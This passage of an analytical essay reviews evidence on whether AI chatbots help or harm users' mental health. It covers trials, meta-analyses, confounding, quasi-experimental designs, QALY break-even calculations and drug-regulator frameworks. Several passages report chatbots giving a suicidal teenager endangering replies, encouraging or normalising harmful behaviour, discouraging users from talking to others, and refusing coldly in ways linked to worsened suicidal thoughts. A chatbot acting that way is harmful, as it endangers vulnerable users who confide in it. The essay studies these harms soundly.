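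*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a longer trial that found no benefit. Investigators randomly assigned 400 pregnant people and new parents from American ethnic minorities to receive either a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's books. After a year, the two groups had almost the same levels of depression and anxiety. Participants did not have to be depressed to enrol, which left less room for improvement, and the chatbot was not mainly for emotional support. Those who used it more were more anxious, but it is unclear whether the chatbot worried them or they consulted it because they were worried.

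Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, suggest that the average effect on depression is small and uncertain. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI. It found an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, or about one point on the PHQ-9, but under a stricter calculation the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The reviewers rated 14 of the trials at high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten trials and finds a larger effect on depression, 0.40, but none on anxiety.

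*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports an average effect of 0.46 across 11 trials. It estimates that a new trial in a similar setting could find anything from a very large benefit to a moderate harm. Products and trials vary so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular chatbot. The effect on anxiety is especially uncertain, because the pooled trials show little or no effect, while Kai's clearest advantage was in reducing anxiety.

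### Trials of ChatGPT

Results from therapy products don't necessarily carry over to general-purpose chatbots. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues making a similar point about companion chatbots, which "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". Kai also passes signs of acute distress to licensed clinicians who can intervene, so its results may partly reflect the clinicians' work.

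In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with a therapy app called ChatMind in 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 used ChatMind, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. Depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the group that did neither. Anxiety and well-being did not differ significantly.

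The two chatbots did about equally well, but the trial was too small to show that they are equivalent. The true difference could plausibly be almost half a standard deviation in either direction. Dropout was also high. The paper's text implies that 37% of participants did not complete the final survey, while one of its tables lists 52% as dropouts. The researchers present the comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot as exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

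In 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a much larger trial comparing different ways of using ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether it makes people more or less lonely than using no chatbot.

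The most widely repeated result from that trial is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end. The researchers assigned only a minimum amount of use, so this result is observational, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Shoshani and colleagues found that very lonely students spent about twice as much time with Kai as the least lonely ones, and also gained more from it.

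Both ChatGPT trials tested GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine was using. The same model can slightly reduce the average depression score of a few dozen volunteers and also give a suicidal teenager replies that endanger him. Neither result is much evidence about the models that have replaced GPT-4o.

The table compares the 2026 trials on depression. Kuta and colleagues take about 3.3 points as the smallest change that matters to patients.

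| Chatbot | Comparison | People compared | Length | Points lower on the PHQ-9 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | Waitlist | 653 | 12 weeks | 1.9 (1.3 to 2.6) |
| Kai | Group therapy | 653 | 12 weeks | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.3) |
| ChatMind | No chatbot | 87 | 3 weeks | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.7) |
| ChatGPT | No chatbot | 103 | 3 weeks | 2.5 (0.3 to 4.6) |
| Maternal health chatbot | Children's books | 400 | 12 months | 0.2 (−0.6 to 1.1) |
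| Wysa | Control group | 46 | 12 weeks | −0.3 (−3.4 to 2.8) |

None of these average differences reaches 3.3 points, and the clearest ones come from comparisons with people who knew they were getting nothing. A better design would keep participants from knowing which treatment they had. Campellone, Flom and colleagues used this design in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, but compared generative and scripted versions of the chatbot Woebot for only two weeks. Such a trial can show what generative AI adds, but not whether either version is better than no chatbot.

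### Converting a result into a number needed to treat

A small average difference can hide a large improvement in some people. The number needed to treat (NNT) is the number of people who must use something for one more of them to reach a good outcome than would have done otherwise:

NNT = 1 / (share who recover with it − share who recover without it)

In the Kai trial, 99 of the chatbot's users began with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and 46 of them were below 10 after 12 weeks. On the waitlist, 18 of 128 were:

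NNT = 1 / (46/99 − 18/128) = 1 / (0.465 − 0.141) ≈ 3

So for about every three such students who used Kai, one more would fall below the cutoff. This is impressive for a cheap product, but the figure depends on the comparison, the date and what happened to the people who dropped out.

| Comparison | Kai | Other group | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist, 12 weeks | 46/99 | 18/128 | 3 |
| Group therapy, 12 weeks | 46/99 | 29/110 | 5 |
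| Waitlist, three months later, those who answered | 29/57 | 31/83 | 7 |
| The same, counting everyone who dropped out as still depressed | 29/99 | 31/128 | 20 |

The 7 and the 20 are especially uncertain, because the difference at three months was not statistically significant. The waitlist group had caught up considerably by then, so some of Kai's benefit may have come from speeding up recoveries that would have happened anyway. Three fewer months of depression is still a real gain.

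An NNT also counts a drop in symptom score from 10 to 9 as a recovery and a drop from 25 to 11 as a failure. It applies only to people like those in the trial, who were students with symptoms of depression who wanted support. Most ChatGPT users don't have depression, so it would be wrong to divide the total number of users by three and conclude that hundreds of millions have recovered. Comparing these gains with deaths requires a common unit, such as the quality-adjusted life year.

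### Why trials miss rare deaths

Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents or adverse events among their participants, 104 of whom used a chatbot. To see how much reassurance that offers, suppose each user has a probability p of suffering some harm during the trial. The chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce no events at least 5% of the time is approximately:

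upper bound = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 104 users the bound is 2.9%, so the trial can't rule out that a chatbot seriously harms one user in 35 within three weeks. The trial was also too small to rule out even a very large increase in suicide. At a rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the expected number among 104 people in three weeks is 0.0008. If ChatGPT and ChatMind had made suicide a thousand times more likely, there would still have been a 43% chance of no suicides in the trial.

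The same rule applies to checks on safeguards. In the Ash pilot, reviewers searched a random sample of 1,200 sessions for crisis messages that the software had missed and found none. The true share of sessions with a missed message could still be as high as 3 / 1,200, or 0.25%, which would be about 19 of the pilot's 7,493 sessions. In a product with millions of sessions a week, the same share would be thousands of sessions each week.

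A trial large enough to measure deaths would have to be enormous. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate from 14 to 28 per 100,000 a year, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection:

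n = 7.84 × (0.00014 + 0.00028) / (0.00014)² = 168,000

To detect a doubling in deaths, researchers would need to follow 336,000 people for a year, more than 300 times as many as in the Kai trial. Even then, they would expect only about 24 deaths in one group and 47 in the other. To detect a 10% increase, which would matter a great deal across a billion users, they would need almost 12 million people in each group.

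Researchers could use a smaller trial if they recruited people at much higher risk. In a population where one person in 200 dies by suicide each year, about 4,700 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But few ethics committees would let researchers give an unproven chatbot to thousands of acutely suicidal people, or withhold help from a control group. Existing trials mostly exclude people at higher risk. The Ash pilot excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, the Kai trial excluded those with severe psychiatric disorders, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. These exclusions protect participants, but they also remove the people a chatbot could harm or help most.

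Counting suicide attempts is more practical. If there are 20 attempts for each death, researchers could detect a doubling in attempts with about 8,400 people per group. No single chatbot trial is close to that size, but pooled trials might be large enough. The FDA pooled 91 trials of GLP-1 drugs in this way to look for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. According to the review Yesil summarises, the 20 generative AI trials reported very little about safety, so they can't be pooled yet. But many of these teams already have relevant data, because the ninth question on the PHQ-9 covers thoughts of death and self-harm. They could publish the answers to that question for each group, including those of people who got worse.

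## Estimating what users would have done without the chatbot

In a randomized trial, the researchers decide what the control group gets, so the comparison is clear. Outside a trial, people without the chatbot might do many different things. A student who confided in ChatGPT at two in the morning might otherwise have woken a flatmate, called a crisis line, searched online, opened another chatbot or lain awake alone. Whether ChatGPT helped or harmed that student depends partly on which of these they would have done.

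### Choosing the comparison

All the numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 distressed people who confide in a chatbot attempt suicide within a year. The second column gives the number of the same 1,000 who would have attempted suicide if they had turned to something else.

| Alternative | Attempts per 1,000 (assumed) | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing | 60 | 20 fewer attempts |
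| A web search | 50 | 10 fewer |
| A safer chatbot | 30 | 10 more |
| A crisis line | 30 | 10 more |
| A friend | 20 | 20 more |
| A therapist | 15 | 25 more |

The same chatbot appears to prevent 20 attempts in the first row and cause 25 in the last. Even the order of the rows is a guess, since a friend may panic or tell the whole school.

The relevant row depends on the decision. A health service that wants to replace therapists with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with therapists, but if its patients would otherwise spend the year on a waiting list, the first row is a more accurate comparison. When a family alleges that a chatbot supplied dangerous information, one obvious comparison is a web search.

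A legislature considering a ban needs an average of the rows, weighted by the share of users who would end up in each. Under a ban, some users would turn to friends, some to search engines and some to a chatbot that the law doesn't cover, while others would have nobody.

### What distressed users would otherwise do

For *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, the polling company Verasight asked 353 American adult users in September 2025 whether they would have someone to talk to about their mental health if they could no longer chat with AI. Of these, 53% had friends and family to talk to, another 22% routinely saw a professional, and 17% had nobody. The remaining 8% said they didn't use a chatbot for mental health after all. Excluding them, about 81% had someone and 19% had nobody.

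But people who have someone to talk to don't always talk to them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53%), while 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. Only about 30% said that professional help was unaffordable, and a similar share said that it wasn't available soon enough.

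One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that if they went into hospital, nobody would be there to watch their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* found that 24% of chatbot users in Britain cited discomfort about talking to friends or family, the same share as cited long waiting times. People interviewed for Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* had told chatbots things they would not tell other people, including, in some cases, a therapist. Without a chatbot, many of these users would probably have told nobody, even though they had friends or a therapist.

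Other answers suggest the opposite. Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants whether AI "substitutes for some support I would otherwise seek" from another person or a professional, and 56% of those in care and 81% of those out of care agreed. Taken literally, these answers mean that AI replaced some human support for most participants. The researchers say their data can't show whether AI displaced other support or filled its absence. People are also poor judges of what they would have done, and "some support" could mean one phone call or a year of therapy.

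### How the split among 1,000 users can reverse the effect

Suppose, for simplicity, that without the chatbot, each of 1,000 distressed users would have spoken either to a friend or to nobody. According to the invented table, 2% of such users would attempt suicide within a year if they spoke to a friend, 6% if they spoke to nobody, and 4% if they spoke to the chatbot.

attempts without the chatbot = (number who would have spoken to someone × 0.02) + (number who would have spoken to nobody × 0.06)

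| Would have spoken to someone | Would have spoken to nobody | Attempts without chatbot | Attempts with chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 810 | 190 | 28 | 40 | 12 more |
| 500 | 500 | 40 | 40 | None |
| 405 | 595 | 44 | 40 | 4 fewer |

The first row assumes that everyone in Verasight's survey who had someone available would have spoken to them, while the last row assumes that only half would have. This changes the estimate from 12 attempts caused by the chatbot to four prevented, even though the chatbot and its users' risks are the same in both rows.

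The table's figures also depend on the assumption that the chatbot completely replaces the friend. Suppose 620 of the 810 people in the first row still talk to their friend, and the chatbot makes no difference to them. It then replaces a friend for 190 people and reaches another 190 who would have had nobody to talk to. The harm and benefit cancel out, so there are 28 attempts with or without the chatbot. With these assumed risks, the chatbot does net good only if it reaches more people who would have had nobody than it draws away from friends.

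In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16% said that AI was their only source of mental health support. Of that group, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the others. So the people with no alternative may also be at the highest risk, and a chatbot's potential benefits and harms may both be concentrated among them.

### Confounding by indication

Researchers can't observe the same person with and without a chatbot, so they compare users with other people. Confounding by indication distorts that comparison, because people already in trouble are more likely to seek out a chatbot. The indication, or reason for use, may be a breakup, a sleepless week or the start of a psychotic episode, and any of these can also lead to a bad outcome.

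A survey of 20,847 American adults, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found that people who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. A small difference in who uses AI could produce that result. If 12.6% of depressed adults and 10% of other adults used AI daily, and AI had no effect on anyone's mood, the odds ratio would be:

(0.126 / 0.874) ÷ (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 1.3

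The 12.6% and the 10% are invented, but they show how little selection it takes.

Asking about harmful replies instead of hours of use leaves the same problem. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 54% of participants had seen a chatbot encourage or normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others, or reinforce an unfounded belief. This was true of 44% of those without active suicidal thoughts, 67% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Chatbots may have made some of these people worse. But people in greater distress also raise more dangerous subjects, giving a chatbot more chances to respond badly, and they may remember the exchanges differently. People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, so average satisfaction would not have revealed the difference in harmful replies.

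Following people over time helps only if researchers measure things in the right order. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier or more personal use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. At the second survey, however, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two standardised associations gives the size of this indirect route:

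−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The association is very small, and Zhang and colleagues measured all three variables at the same time. A sharp drop in mood might have led a user to stop seeing friends and start talking to a chatbot.

### Target trial emulation

Researchers can reduce confounding by writing down the trial they would ideally run: who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and what they would measure. They then find people in existing data who behaved like each group, and weight them so that the groups are similar at the start.

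Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, emulated a trial using three waves of an American survey from June 2024 to January 2025. Of 19,099 adults at baseline, 15% used generative AI several times a week or more. At follow-up, these frequent users had slightly better PHQ-9 depression scores than the others, but the difference of −0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59) is easily explained by chance. The researchers also found no significant evidence that any subgroup responded differently.

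The key assumption is that the researchers measured everything that affects both AI use and later depression. It fails if, for example, people use AI more after a bereavement that the survey didn't cover. Dropout could also bias the results, since only 3,109 people (16%) returned for follow-up. If heavy users who became depressed were especially unlikely to return, the study would have missed the harm. The study also grouped people by how often they were using AI at baseline, so anyone who had tried it, felt worse and stopped would have counted as an infrequent user.

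The result is still better evidence than the 30% higher odds in the cross-sectional survey, because it accounts for earlier differences. It makes a large average effect of ordinary AI use on depression unlikely. The survey covered AI use at work, at school and in private life, so it provides much weaker evidence about people who confide in a chatbot.

### Difference-in-differences

Another design compares how much users change with how much similar non-users change over the same period:

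effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

If suicidal posts rose from 2% to 4% of users' posts and from 1% to 1.5% of non-users' posts, the estimated effect would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points. Users can start out more distressed without biasing the result, as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used the chatbot. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

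In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" with users who posted in forums about ChatGPT-style chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. Software trained on mental health forums classified what each person wrote in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Suicidal language rose more among Replika users than in the three comparison groups, by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.61 (apparently in percentage points of posts). Language expressing loneliness also rose more, by 0.58, 0.58 and 0.44.

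The parallel trends assumption would fail if a divorce led someone both to install Replika and to write about suicide. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but this check can't rule out a divorce that happens just as someone starts using the app. They acknowledge that unmeasured life events may have influenced the results.

Using the date of each person's first post in a Replika forum causes further problems. That post may come months after they first use the app, and they may write it because something has gone wrong with the app. None of them had posted in a Replika forum before their own date, so if the software counted posts in those forums, where people often discuss loneliness and loss, some of the increase could reflect a new place to write about feelings they already had.

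Interviews with 18 companion-app users make displacement plausible for at least some people. One user no longer saw a need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Another used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend, which is closer to the opposite of displacement. The Reddit result justifies studying companion apps more closely, but it doesn't establish that they make people suicidal.

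### Self-controlled case series

Drug-safety researchers often compare each person with themselves at different times. In a self-controlled case series, they study only people who had the event, and compare how often it happened while each person was exposed to the drug with how often it happened at other times. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as childhood trauma or a long-standing diagnosis, from the comparison.

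Suppose 300 people went to an emergency department after harming themselves during one year. Weeks of heavy chatbot use made up a quarter of their time but included 120 of the visits:

relative rate = (120 / 0.25) ÷ (180 / 0.75) = 2

In this invented example, the rate is twice as high in weeks of heavy use, but that reflects the chatbot's effect only if people don't use chatbots more when their risk is already rising. A person's mood may determine when they use a chatbot, whereas the timing of vaccination depends largely on a clinic's schedule.

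The standard design also assumes that the event doesn't change later exposure. Death ends exposure, so studying suicide requires a modified version with its own assumptions. People who talk to a chatbot every day have no unexposed weeks for comparison. The design would suit non-fatal events among people who use chatbots on and off, if researchers had exact dates from company logs and hospital records.

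### Randomized encouragement

Researchers who can't ethically make people use a chatbot, or stop them, can randomly encourage some of them. They might give half of a group a free subscription, then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second use the chatbot, and the first group's average PHQ-9 score ends up 0.3 points lower:

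effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in use = 0.3 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 1.5 points

This assumes that the offer affects people only by changing whether they use the chatbot, and that it doesn't discourage anyone from using it. The first assumption would fail if the offer included a message about looking after your mental health that led some people to call a friend. The result applies only to people whose behaviour the offer changed. Someone who already talks to ChatGPT for four hours a day would use it either way, so the study wouldn't measure its effect on them.

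The method also needs a sample 25 times as large as an ordinary trial's, because the offer changes the behaviour of only a fifth of the group. Detecting a doubling of suicide would take 336,000 people in an ordinary trial but 8.4 million with this method, and only a large technology company could run a study that size.

A lab could more easily test the effect of encouraging users to seek human help. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support, which nearly 90% had received, had no detectable link with contacting a professional. These are only correlations, and chatbots may suggest contacting friends mainly to people who mention having them. A lab could randomly vary the suggestion to learn whether the wording itself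 makes a difference.

### Sudden product changes

When a company retires a model or bans an age group, many people lose a chatbot on the same day for reasons unrelated to their own mood. Researchers can use an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before the loss and compares it with what happened afterward. This assumes that the trend would have continued if users had kept the chatbot.

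Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, identified 30 changes that disrupted users' relationships with chatbots on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They included OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s that November. Across the changes they analysed, language expressing anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately in Reddit forums about the products. Suicidal language rose more when the change took away more of what had sustained the relationship.

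The selection of events probably exaggerates the typical reaction. Unless a platform shut down or users lost access completely, a change qualified only if users were known to have reacted badly to it. Upset users may also have arrived to protest while contented users who rarely write stayed silent, which would raise the average distress in a forum even if no individual felt worse.

These studies measure the effect of losing a chatbot, which can differ from the effect of never having had one. A user's grief when a companion disappears doesn't show whether it had been helping or harming them. Smokers, for example, feel worse for weeks after quitting, even though smoking was harming them. The distress still matters to anyone planning to withdraw a chatbot.

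Researchers could use Character.AI's ban on users under 18 to check whether self-harm changed differently among 17-year-olds, who lost access, and 18-year-olds, who kept it. This would work only if self-harm had followed similar trends at both ages before the ban, the company knew users' real ages, and few 17-year-olds moved to ChatGPT. Even then, only a large effect would be detectable, because most teenagers of either age don't use Character.AI.

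### Why the 2026 JAMA study is not evidence about chatbots

An April 2026 study in the medical journal *JAMA* looked at the launch of the three-digit crisis line 988 in July 2022. It found that suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 fell well below the expected number between then and December 2024. The government accompanied the launch with a $1.5 billion effort to expand crisis centres, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026). ChatGPT also launched during that period, so someone could easily misread the result as evidence that chatbots are harmless or even protective.

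According to Scientific American, the researchers estimated how many young people would have died by suicide if 988 had not launched and compared that with the actual number. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline tied to drop in suicides in teens* reports 35,529 suicides, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected. Suicides were 18.2% below expectation in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%) and 10.6% below in the ten where calls rose least (by 24%).

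The difference between the states supports the idea that 988 helped. But a straight line through those two points still gives a drop of about 9% when calls don't increase, so much of the fall probably had other causes, or the forecast was too high. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) also notes that the researchers can't say 988 was the only cause.

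A national total like this one could hide a harmful effect of chatbots. If a fifth of these young people had confided in chatbots, and this had raised their risk by 10%, the total would have been only 2% higher and would still have fallen. The study is more useful for choosing what to compare chatbots with. If a crisis line can prevent deaths, a chatbot could do serious harm by keeping people from calling one, or a great deal of good by getting more of them to call.

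### Which effects these studies could have detected

No published study appears to have compared deaths or psychiatric admissions among chatbot users with those among similar non-users. Reports of such events, like the media cases that Hudon reviewed, lack a comparison group. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* describes 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three of whom said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after chatbot exchanges in which they felt rejected or invalidated. We can't tell from three patients how common this is, but if it happens elsewhere, a chatbot that refuses too coldly could also do harm.

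The emulated trial could have detected a change of about one point in frequent users' average depression score, and its interval makes an average worsening of more than 0.6 points unlikely. A much larger effect in a minority could have gone unnoticed. For example, if one in ten frequent users relied on AI for emotional support and their scores rose by five points, the average would rise by only 0.5, which is within the interval. A five-point rise would be enough to move many of those users from mild to moderate depression. The study could have missed a large benefit to them for the same reason.

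The survey could not have detected an effect on suicide. The American suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*. At that rate, we would expect about 0.2 suicides among the 2,862 frequent users over the survey's seven months. The follow-up would also have missed anyone who died, along with the 84% who didn't return for other reasons.

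The Reddit studies could detect fairly small changes in what people write because they cover so many posts. But someone may write about suicide more often because they are in greater danger or because they have found a place to talk about it. At the general suicide rate, fewer than one death would be expected in a year among the 1,984 Replika users, and on Reddit a user who dies looks the same as one who has stopped posting.

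At the general rate, about 142 of a million users would die by suicide in a year. A study that linked their accounts to death records could reliably detect an increase of roughly a quarter. If there are 20 attempts for every death and hospitals recorded them all, it could detect an increase in attempts of about 5%. But distressed people may have several times the average risk. A small error in measuring how distressed users were before they started using the chatbot could therefore produce a difference of 5% or even 25% by itself, and adding another million users would not correct it.

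## Putting deaths and small gains on one scale

Benefits and harms are measured in different units, such as points on a depression questionnaire and deaths. To compare them, health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Suppose depression lowers someone's quality of life to 0.70, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. If a chatbot raises it to 0.78 for three months, that person gains 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 QALYs, equivalent to about one week of full health.

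### The break-even point

The basic calculation adds up the small gains and subtracts the deaths:

net benefit = (users × average gain) + (deaths prevented − deaths caused) × QALYs lost per death

Researchers proposed similar calculations for drug regulators in 2007 at a London workshop held by the Office of Health Economics (OHE).

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users. In a year, 5% of them gain 0.02 QALYs each and the rest gain nothing. Each suicide is a loss of 40 QALYs, and 14 of every 100,000 users would die by suicide even without the chatbot.

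total gain = 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10,000 QALYs

break-even deaths = 10,000 / 40 = 250

expected deaths without the chatbot = 10,000,000 × 0.00014 = 1,400

break-even relative risk = (1,400 + 250) / 1,400 ≈ 1.18

On these assumptions, the chatbot does more good than harm unless it causes at least 250 more deaths than it prevents. If each person who benefits gains only 0.002 QALYs, the total gain falls to 1,000 QALYs and the break-even point to 25 deaths, or a relative risk of about 1.02. Both per-person gains are assumptions, because the trials described earlier measured symptoms rather than QALYs and mostly enrolled distressed volunteers.

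The number of users cancels out of the relative risk:

break-even relative risk = 1 + average gain / (base rate × QALYs lost per death)

A chatbot with a billion users therefore has the same break-even risk as one with ten thousand. The break-even risk depends on the average gain across all users, including those who gain nothing. In the first example that average is 0.001 QALYs, or about nine hours of full health a year. If half the people who benefited would have got the same relief from a friend, the average gain would halve, and the break-even risk would fall to 1.09.

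A product with small benefits must be very safe, and its maker would struggle to prove that it is. Investigators who linked accounts to death records could reliably detect an 18% increase in suicides among about 1.8 million users followed for a year. To detect a 1.8% increase, they would need about 180 million users, even if they knew exactly how many deaths to expect.

The calculation also leaves out harms other than death. About 2,500 of the 10 million users would develop a psychotic disorder in a year even without the chatbot. If the chatbot raised that number by 10% and each extra case led to a loss of 5 QALYs, the total loss of 1,250 QALYs would lower the break-even point from 250 deaths to 219.

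The 40 QALYs per death are another assumption, and a contentious one. If an analyst assumes that people who die by suicide would have spent their remaining years at 60% of full health, the loss per death falls to 24 QALYs and the break-even risk rises to 1.30. The chatbot then looks more acceptable only because the analyst has valued the lives of depressed people less. This discount may also be factually wrong, since many people recover after a suicidal crisis, and a regulator can reasonably refuse to apply it.

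### When the average hides a high-risk group

Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million users have a suicide rate of one in 200 a year. They make up 1% of users but account for 500 of the 1,400 expected deaths. The next table compares them with all users and with a group of teenagers. All the inputs are invented.

| Group | Expected deaths per 100,000 | Average gain (QALYs) | QALYs lost per death | Break-even extra deaths per 100,000 | Break-even relative risk |
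|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 14 | 0.001 | 40 | 2.5 | 1.18 |
| High-risk users, same gain | 500 | 0.001 | 40 | 2.5 | 1.005 |
| High-risk users, 20 times the gain | 500 | 0.02 | 40 | 50 | 1.10 |
| Teenagers | 6 | 0.001 | 60 | 1.7 | 1.28 |

High-risk users have a lower break-even relative risk than other people, even if they gain 20 times as much, because a small percentage increase in a high suicide rate means many deaths. Teenagers have the highest break-even relative risk, although the fewest extra deaths would cancel out their benefits. Few teenagers die by suicide to begin with, so a large percentage increase adds few deaths. Comparisons between groups therefore need to include extra deaths per 100,000 as well as relative risk.

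Separating users by risk can change the decision. If the chatbot raises everyone's risk by 20% and everyone has the same average gain, it causes 280 deaths, a loss of 11,200 QALYs against a gain of 10,000. A regulator who looked only at the total would reject it. But the 9.9 million lower-risk users gain a net 2,700 QALYs, while the 100,000 high-risk users lose a net 3,900. If the company could identify the high-risk users, protecting them would do more good than withdrawing the chatbot from everyone.

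### How drug regulators organise the comparison

Drug regulators rarely reduce a decision to a single number. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a qualitative table with four rows: the condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefit, and its risks, along with ways to manage them. In each row, reviewers enter the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They then make an overall judgement without having to state how many relieved symptoms would justify one death.

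The FDA is likely to tolerate less risk of serious harm when users may be healthy or safer treatments exist. It may also reject a drug that some patients would knowingly accept, for instance if its benefits are modest or vary widely and its serious, irreversible harms are hard to predict or reduce. Emotional-support chatbots fit that description well.

The same guidance lists findings that can support approval despite a serious risk. The maker might identify a group for whom the benefits outweigh the risks, or show that safeguards work. Patients might also be able to tell early whether a drug is helping, and stop if it isn't. This last condition is doubtful for chatbots, because attachment to a companion may keep someone talking to it even when it is making them worse.

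European regulators have worked with a more detailed checklist, PrOACT-URL, which EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) recommends. It has 12 steps under eight headings: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. Assessors put every effect that could change the decision into one table, with a definition, a unit, the results for each option and any remaining doubts. The "alternatives" heading would be especially useful for chatbots, because assessors would have to say whether they are comparing the product with nothing, a safer version or a therapist. Under "linked decisions", they check whether they have judged similar products in the same way.

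For difficult or contentious cases, the EMA team suggests adding multi-criteria decision analysis. Assessors score each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, give the criteria weights that add up to 100, and calculate a weighted average. Here is an invented comparison of two versions of a chatbot:

| Criterion | Weight | Existing version | More guarded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of distress | 42 | 80 | 50 |
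| Safety in a crisis | 58 | 40 | 60 |
| Weighted average | | 56.8 | 55.8 |

The existing version wins by one point. If the assessors moved three points of weight from relief to safety, the guarded version would win 56.1 to 55.6. The EMA team's charts show a result in red when a shift of less than five points in one weight would reverse it. In field tests, teams of four to six assessors built models like this for five drugs, and each model took less than a working day.

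*Multi-criteria decision analysis for benefit-risk analysis by national regulatory authorities* (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022) recommends that more regulators adopt the method. Its main advantage is that it separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If two assessors agree on every score but reach opposite conclusions, they can see that they differ over the weights. The risk is that people may mistake a score of 80, which is often a guess, for a measurement.

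Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a useful precedent because it helps many patients but can lead to PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection. *PrOACT-URL Framework*, from the European drug-safety project IMI PROTECT, describes an analysis that included the PML cases and still favoured natalizumab over the other treatments. The analysts knew how often PML had occurred, and it is so rare in other people that they could attribute most cases to the drug. People investigating deaths linked to chatbots have neither a known rate nor such a clear basis for attributing the deaths. The project's *What are the lessons learned?* says that the hardest problem was choosing how far ahead to look. The analysts chose two years, the length of the main trials, whereas most chatbot trials last only weeks. They acknowledged that even two years could miss rare or slow harms.

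### Setting the standard of proof by the cost of a mistake

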